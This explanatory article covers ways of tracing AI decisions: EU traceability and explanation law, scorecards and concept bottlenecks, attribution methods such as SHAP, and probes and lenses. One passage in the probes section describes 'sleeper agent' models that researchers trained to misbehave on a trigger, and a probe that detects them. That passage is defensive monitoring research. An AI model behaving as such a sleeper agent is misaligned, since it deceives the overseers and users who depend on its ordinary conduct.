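# Using interpretability methods to check whether an AI model's decisions can be traced

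## What it means to trace an AI decision

An AI model turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the people who rely on the output usually see none of them. Tracing a decision means explaining the internal steps that led from one particular input to one particular output. The methods for doing this come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained models have learned and how they compute. There is no design document to consult, because nobody wrote the procedure the model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

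A language model continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin", though the sentence never mentions Texas. A person would get there in two steps, placing Dallas in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, and an auditor might reasonably want to know whether the model did the same. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They found internal activity that stood for Dallas, then for Texas, and then a combination of Texas with "capital" that led to "Austin". They also interfered with these steps to check that the answer depended on them.

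The answer "Austin" alone could not have shown how the model reached it, because much cruder processes can produce the same answer. Dallas and Austin appear together in a great deal of text, and the model could have learned a direct association between the two names. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Asking more questions helps somewhat, since a model that also gets from Chicago to Springfield and from Miami to Tallahassee is less likely to be relying on loose association, but each question tests only its own case. To trace the decision, an auditor would have to check whether a representation of Texas formed inside the model, whether it came from "Dallas", whether "Austin" depended on it, and what else contributed to the answer.

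### Two meanings of traceability

European policy documents use "traceability" differently, to mean record-keeping. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, defined the term in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), in a passage that the EU-funded project PANELFIT reproduces in its guidance. Under this definition, developers should document the data sets and processes behind a decision, including how people gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used, and should also record the system's decisions. These records should let someone find out why a decision was wrong and stop it happening again.

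Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, follows this usage and distinguishes three terms. Interpretability concerns how a model works and how it produced a given output. Transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern the system. Traceability concerns what information an investigator needs. Mittelstadt warns that the records have to accumulate while the system runs, because nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without the right data.

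The EU's AI Act turns record-keeping into a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. (Any right of an affected person to an explanation is a separate matter.) Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, such systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three things: spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article sets a minimum:

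- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This duty does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, such as recruitment. The duty applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. The legislators said they delayed it because the technical standards and the national bodies that will assess compliance were late.

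Outside biometrics, Article 12 leaves the contents of the log fairly open. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and suggests including unique identifiers for data sets and for the run that generated the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on complying with the article, reports that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to outside tools, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody really exercises. That may well be right, but the extra records would cover how people and the system interact, and would not show how the system reached an answer, such as how it got from Dallas to Austin.

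Engineers working on self-driving cars have a definition that does cover a system's internal process. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) call a system traceable if an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. They distinguish this from several related terms. A decision is justifiable if one can explain why the output was good without referring to how it was produced, so an atlas is enough to justify the answer "Austin" to the Dallas question. A system is explainable if it gives an explanation along with its output. A model that adds "because Dallas is in Texas" meets that condition, but Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that such an explanation may not reflect the causal chain at all. No large language model is interpretable in their sense, which requires a system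 simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the process behind it.

A log can be complete in the policy sense without showing what caused a decision. Suppose the record of the Dallas question holds the exact sentence, the answer, the time, the model version and every document in the training data. An investigator with access to the model could then rerun it and save every number it computes. A modest model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per word at each layer would produce two million unlabelled numbers for a ten-word sentence, counting only the running totals between layers. When Anthropic published its first map of concepts inside one of its Claude models, it conceded that opening the black box does not necessarily help, because it reveals only a long list of numbers. Mittelstadt's warning stands because the investigator needs the log to rerun the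 model, but turning the rerun into a chain of causes takes further work.

By Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition, any system that relies on a black box is untraceable, and a system made entirely of open components can be untraceable too if it is big enough. According to Mittelstadt, a model may be a black box because its internals are hidden from the observer or because they are visible but too complex to understand. Outsiders often face both problems with a commercial language model, while its developer faces only the complexity. It is therefore more useful to treat traceability as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no verdict, and from here on "traceability" means the degree to which an outsider can obtain an account of the internal steps and check it.

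### From tokens to an answer

Describing the steps requires some technical background. The transformer is the dominant design for language models, and its structure suits tracing fairly well.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model updates the vector at each token position through a stack of layers, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the vector that the model computes at one layer and position an "activation".

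Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If hₖ₋₁ is the residual stream as it enters layer k, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer does the following:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. For every position, each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position entry by entry with each key at that position and earlier ones, sums the products to get a score for each key, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position.

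The MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (in the original design, one that sets negative entries to zero), and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

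After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Austin" is 2 higher than the logit for "Houston", the model gives "Austin" e², or about 7.4, times the probability of "Houston".

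In the Dallas sentence, the model computes its answer at the last token, "is", one position after "Dallas". Only attention heads carry information across positions, so if the answer depends on "Dallas", at least one head must have moved information from there to "is". This doesn't establish what information the head moved. An MLP at the "Dallas" position might have added Texas to the residual stream before a head copied it across. A head could also have moved Dallas itself, with the step to Texas happening at "is" or not at all.

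Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector equals the initial one plus everything the heads and MLPs added. For a given run, one can therefore split the logit for "Austin" into a contribution from each component, provided one holds the rescaling fixed. This split is useful, but it identifies only the components that contributed directly to the answer. If most of the score comes from an MLP near the end, the split doesn't show what caused that MLP's output.

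### Features, and why they overlap

In the simplest case, "activity that stands for Texas" would be the activity of a single Texas neuron, whose value is large when Texas is relevant and near zero otherwise. Researchers have found neurons that behave roughly like this, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. They measure how strongly the Texas feature is present by multiplying the activation entry by entry with the Texas direction and summing the results. They strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction to the activation. Barez and colleagues count the success of these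 methods as support for the assumption, at least for some concepts. They also list counterexamples in which the model represents a property in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form, and they treat the assumption as a useful approximation rather than a law.

A model that represents features as directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. A model can add a third, but the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Suppose a toy model has two neurons and must represent three features, "Texas", "capital city" and "the text is in French". It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, with Texas at (1, 0), capital at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows what the model stores in four cases and the resulting measurement along each direction.

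| Active features | Stored numbers | Texas reading | Capital reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Capital | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Texas and capital | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the scheme works because the other two readings are negative, and a function that sets negatives to zero removes them. When Texas and capital are both active, as the Dallas question would require, the right two features still come out, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel and all three readings are zero. Superposition therefore loses little information as long as few features are active at once. Real models have thousands of dimensions, where many directions can be nearly at right angles, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than here.

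The single neurons in the toy model are hard to interpret. The first is positive when the text is about Texas and negative when it is about a capital or in French, so someone who sees −0.5 cannot tell which of the latter two applies. Superposition on a larger scale would explain why so many neurons look polysemantic, and why researchers train separate networks to learn a dictionary of directions instead of reading neurons one by one. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they note that dictionary methods can recover sensible features even without superposition. An auditor should therefore treat a list of features as one possible way of dividing up the activations.

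### Four questions to ask of a trace

Claims to have traced a decision vary widely in what they establish. To sort them, a reader can ask whether the information is present in the model, whether the model uses it to make the decision, whether the steps form a procedure that a person can follow, and how much of the decision is left out.

The presence of information in a model's activations is the easiest to show. If a simple classifier can learn to predict "Texas" from the activations at the word "Dallas", the information is there. But it may well also be there in a sentence about the weather in Dallas, where nobody asked about states. Barez and colleagues stress that decoding a property from a model's activations is not, by itself, causal evidence about the property's role in the computation.

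Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an experiment, and two kinds are common in this field. In ablation, a researcher replaces part of a model's activations with a neutral value and observes what changes. In activation patching, the researcher replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose someone replaces the activations believed to hold "Texas" with their counterparts from the same sentence about Chicago, and the model now answers "Springfield". The answer then depends on something those activations carry. Determining whether that is the state or only the city requires a more careful choice of sentences.

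A list of the parts that matter doesn't yet describe a procedure. For the Dallas sentence, the procedure would be to find the state and then find its capital. If the model follows this procedure, putting in any other state at the middle step should produce that state's capital. Not every computation has to reduce to a procedure like this. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may consistently use concepts for which people have no word. A chain that runs through several of these concepts could be causally accurate, but the auditor still couldn't understand it.

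Whether a model's procedure is logical is a separate question from whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It identifies the state as Texas and looks up the capital, but it has wrongly learned that the capital is Houston. Each step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. Another model goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" because the words often occur together. Its answer is right, but it never identifies the state, so it might still answer "Austin" if asked for the capital of the country containing Dallas. The first model needs one corrected fact, while the second lacks a step in its procedure. A test that scores only answers would pass only the second model, and an auditor who looks only for sensible reasoning would pass only the first.

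The hardest thing to establish about a trace is usually what it leaves out. An experiment can show that one pathway matters without revealing the others that contribute to the same answer, which Barez and colleagues describe as a basic limitation of the approach. Their example is refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. Long outputs are also difficult to trace, because most current methods for mapping internal pathways explain one token at a time, which suits a one-word answer such as "Austin". A medical recommendation or loan assessment that runs to several paragraphs consists of hundreds of tokens, each depending on the text before it, and Barez and colleagues report that summarising the computation behind such an output remains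 a challenge.

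## Readable models and scores for individual inputs

A person can trace some models with pencil and paper, because there are few steps between input and output and all of them are open to view. Lenders have long used one such model, the scorecard. It awards points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 50:

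| Input | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | under €20,000: 0 | €20,000 to €40,000: 15 | over €40,000: 25 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 0 | 1 to 5 years: 10 | over 5 years: 20 |
| Missed payments, past two years | two or more: 0 | one: 10 | none: 30 |

An applicant who earns €28,000, has spent three years in the same job and has missed one payment gets 15 + 10 + 10 = 35 points, so the lender refuses the loan. The table also shows what would have changed the result. With no missed payment, the applicant would have scored 55 and passed. A higher income or a longer time in the job adds at most 10 points, so neither would be enough alone, though both together would. The decision depends on nothing else, so the trace is complete.

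Statisticians call this an additive model. In general form it is

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each function f depends on one input only. An income of €28,000 therefore adds 15 points for everybody, whatever the rest of the application looks like.

A decision tree works differently, since the answer to one test determines which test comes next. Suppose another lender's tree begins with missed payments. Applicants who have missed none get the loan if they earn at least €20,000. For those who have missed any, the next test is whether they have been in their job for over five years. The lender refuses those who have not, and the rest still need an income of at least €25,000.

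This tree rejects the same applicant after two tests, neither of which uses income. Both lenders refuse the loan, but for different reasons. With more time in the job, the applicant would have got the loan under the tree but would have had only 45 points under the scorecard.

Regression models and decision trees become hard to read if they grow large enough. *Task 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists both as broadly interpretable, depending on how many inputs they use. It classes random forests, which combine the results of many trees, as black boxes. A person could read any single tree in the forest and still have no practical way to follow the combined result.

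### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues set out in 2020, uses two stages to handle inputs that aren't already a short list of facts, such as photographs and letters. A neural network first predicts a small set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. A simpler model then uses only those concepts to compute the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spur can correct that entry and see the resulting grade. The second stage is about as traceable as a scorecard, but the network that predicts the concepts is as opaque as any other neural network.

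The design has a weakness called leakage, in which the concepts carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose a bank's network reads application letters and scores "steady income" from 0 to 1. Two applicants both have steady incomes, but the network gives 0.96 to the one from a wealthy district and 0.91 to the other. Anyone checking the concepts would read both numbers as "yes". But if the second stage multiplies this concept by 100, the gap adds five points to the first applicant's score, and the applicant's district has affected the decision without appearing anywhere in the trace. When engineers train both stages together, training will reinforce gaps like this whenever they improve the final predictions.

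Mahinpei and colleagues observed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), where concept models encoded information beyond the concepts people had defined. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the gap in the bank example, but it may reduce accuracy if the named concepts don't hold enough information for the task. Joint training can also still push a borderline concept towards whichever value improves the final answer.

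### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

The usual alternative to a readable model is an opaque one with an explanation added afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued against this where decisions can seriously harm people. If an added explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing it.

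An explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs, so agreement on outputs isn't enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, included race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that the imitation therefore can't establish what COMPAS computes, but doesn't claim that COMPAS is fair. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

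COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. A judge could check this model by eye and would notice that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

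Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate than readable ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from being able to interpret the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced the data.

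This evidence doesn't apply to text and images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The ICO expects the most effective methods for classifying images and recognising speech to be opaque. The gap between readable and opaque models is even wider for language, since nobody has a scorecard that can respond sensibly to an arbitrary question, although researchers have trained some language models to have unusually small circuits.

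Rudin's argument therefore seems strong for credit and bail, where decisions rest on a few named facts, but of little use to someone auditing a chatbot. The ICO similarly tells organisations to avoid black boxes when they process social or demographic data, and notes that the standards of justification for credit decisions largely require transparent systems. It also reports that banks and insurers increasingly train opaque "challenger" models on the same data to benchmark a readable model or choose its inputs, but use the readable one for decisions about customers.

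### Crediting the inputs of an opaque model

The most common approach for opaque models is attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to one output. These scores don't show the steps between input and output. For the Dallas question, an attribution method would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" whether or not the model identified Texas as an intermediate step.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a small readable model around a single input. The software makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words at random, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They depend on how the software alters the input and how quickly the weight falls with distance, both of which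 the user has to choose.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are inputs, and the "winnings" are the difference between the model's output on the actual case and its output on a baseline, such as a typical applicant. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when input i switches. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

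φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest keep their baseline values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Ten inputs make 1,024 possible sets and thirty make over a billion, so the popular software package SHAP relies on approximations. SHAP also averages over many baseline cases drawn from the data instead of using one.

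The method gives exact results for the scorecard. Compared with a baseline applicant who has full marks (25 + 20 + 30 = 75), our applicant has Shapley values of −10 for income, −10 for the job and −20 for the missed payment. Each value equals the points lost in that row, and together they add up to the whole difference of −40.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, suits neural networks because it uses their slopes. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual case x and adds up the gradients on the way:

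IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs.

### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose A means "has missed a payment" and B means "has been in the job for less than a year". One lender refuses applicants when A and B are both true, and another refuses them when at least one is true. Both lenders therefore refuse an applicant for whom A and B are both true. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and in the baseline A and B are both false.

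| Order of switching | Change when A switches, "A and B" | Change when A switches, "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B first, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value of A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B also gets 0.5 under both rules, since the two inputs play the same part. But the applicant has to fix only one of the problems to get a loan from the first lender, and both to get one from the second.

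Integrated gradients can also give an input the same score under an "and" rule as under an "or" rule. The smooth functions AB for "and" and A + B − AB for "or" give the right answers whenever A and B are 0 or 1. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient with respect to A is α under the "and" rule and 1 − α under the "or" rule, and both average 0.5 along the line.

The plain gradient at the applicant's actual position separates the rules in this example. It is 1 for each input under "and" and 0 under "or", where changing one input alone makes no difference. Whether LIME separates them depends on how it weights the four combinations of A and B. With equal weights, its coefficients are 0.5 under both rules. With almost no weight on the case where both are false, they are about 1 under "and" and about 0 under "or". But a score of 0 could mislead the second lender's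 applicant into concluding that neither problem mattered.

### Testing the scores

For images, attribution methods often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. These maps can look convincing even when they don't depend on anything the model has learned. Rudin shows nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. Rudin points out that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't explain how the network uses it.

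In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the model learned. Maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were largely insensitive to the weights in the later layers. Some of these resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. This evidence is old and covers only particular methods. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can respond to the weights and still be wrong about which pixels matter.

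*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a later, more general result about methods with two properties that their designers usually present as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

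The theorem concerns someone who uses such scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the case in question, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Call the rate at which this person correctly accepts the first description the specificity, and the rate at which they correctly accept the second the sensitivity, taking the worst case over all the models that fit each description. Then, however they use the scores,

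specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

A model with income as its only input illustrates why. Completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output. If the applicant's chance of approval and the average are both 40%, the score must be zero, whether the chance of approval rises steeply, falls or stays level just above the applicant's income. Linearity extends this argument to each input in a model that adds up separate functions of several inputs. The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with any behaviour far away, which include neural networks of reasonable size but not simple linear models.

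Misreading Shapley values has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, but a value near zero doesn't show that.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the scores work well on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (including one on credit approval) and three image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to measure how the model responded. They then checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

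SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some tables. Every method was near chance on images, but the image test is harsh because it treats each pixel as a separate input, while a radiologist would care about regions. The table results are more troubling for loans, since a rejected applicant would ask the questions these experiments tested.

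As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model many times. In their example, a model has ten inputs, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the real dependencies with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. This takes little compute for a credit model, but the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the user wants to change at once.

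Inputs that carry almost the same information, such as income and tax paid, are also difficult to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* depends on the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different members of a pair of correlated inputs. One model may rely on income, and its retrained successor on tax. Using the same ranking of inputs for both models would then misdescribe one of them, unless the ranking leaves income and tax unordered. This doesn't prevent anyone from tracing the decisions of one fixed model, but a bank that retrains its model every month could give two identical applicants different main reasons.

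Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that leading attribution methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same model, and that practitioners chose between them by ad hoc rules. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case in which SHAP and integrated gradients differ and it isn't clear which is correct. They also cite work in which one version of SHAP gives large scores to completely irrelevant inputs.

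There is little evidence that the scores help people, and the best-known experiments are several years old. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour and found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME applied to tabular data. People's own ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

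### What European law requires

A person refused a loan has some legal right to know why. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, noted that lawyers had disagreed over whether these words amount to a right to an explanation.

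In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far changes in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

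The AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply, for instance when a bank employee uses a score to make the decision.

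It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The delays published in the Official Journal of the European Union cover parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

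The scorecard and the tree could meet both demands if the lender explains the applicant's own case instead of just sending the table. An applicant who is told "You were 15 points short, and without the missed payment you would have passed" learns which data counted, how they counted and what would have changed the result. A concept bottleneck could support a similar answer if the lender has checked it for leakage.

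SHAP and integrated gradients are a poor basis for such an answer. They can list the influential data, but the "and" and "or" lenders would send identical lists to applicants who need different advice. A lender with an opaque model would do better to rerun it with altered data, which addresses the court's suggestion directly and needs no access to the model's internals. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an Article 86 explanation must also enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. Reruns could help with this too, for example by showing that changing only the district reverses a refusal. The lender would still struggle to describe the procedure the model applied, because neither reruns nor input scores show the steps between the input and the decision.

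## Reading what an intermediate layer holds

To see those steps, a researcher has to look inside the model while it runs. In the Dallas example, the residual stream at an intermediate layer may contain a representation of "Texas" after the model has read "Dallas" and before it produces "Austin". The two main ways to read the activation there are to train a classifier to detect one property chosen in advance, or to convert the activation into a ranked list of words.

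### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, about half of them concerning places in Texas. For each sentence, the researcher saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position, together with the label "Texas" or "not Texas". A linear probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

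Here h is the activation, and w · h measures it along a direction w, the same way researchers measure a feature's strength. Training adjusts w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the Texas sentences and close to 0 for the others.

The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, preferably of a different kind. If every training sentence has the form "She flew to Dallas", the probe may learn to recognise the names of a few cities, and more sentences of the same form won't expose this. "They toured the Alamo" is a better test because it implies Texas without naming a city.

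Good results on new data can still reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, for instance by tossing a coin for each city and giving that city the same label in every sentence. A probe that still predicts the labels well must have memorised which city got which. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

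selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large nonlinear probe scores 97% on Texas and 85% on the coin tosses, while a linear one scores 93% and 55%. The linear probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 38 points compared with the nonlinear probe's 12, so it is better evidence that the model itself represents Texas. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works. As an extreme case, they cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a procedure of the researcher's choice.

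Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Later layers read the residual stream through their own weights. If none of those weights respond to the direction w, the model can carry "Texas" to the last layer without affecting the answer. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have detected a correlated property, such as cattle and oil, instead of the state.

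One way to test for use is to delete what the probe found. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher removes the part of the activation that lies along w and lets the model continue:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting that direction stops the model from answering "Austin", the answer probably depended on it, although the deletion may have damaged other concepts too. If the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

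For some purposes, it is enough that information is available in a layer. A safety monitor, for example, needs to detect dangerous behaviour but doesn't have to explain it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The team took the average activation for one set of short dialogues and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. In one example pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered "yes" in one dialogue and "no" in the other. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher along the resulting direction than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%).

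That figure comes from models with planted behaviour, and MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed it to how clearly the behaviour stood out in the activations. Behaviour that nobody planted may stand out less. When the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can also make most alarms false. If 1 response in 500 is dangerous, a probe that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

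### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Lenses get around this by using the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes W_U, the matrix that normally produces the logits after the last layer, and applies it to the activation h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

logits = W_U h_ℓ

The reading is the list of tokens with the highest logits. It tends to make sense near the end of the model, because the last few layers leave much of the residual stream unchanged. Earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction, in which case applying W_U produces noise.

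The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, tries to correct for this by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

logits = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match exactly.

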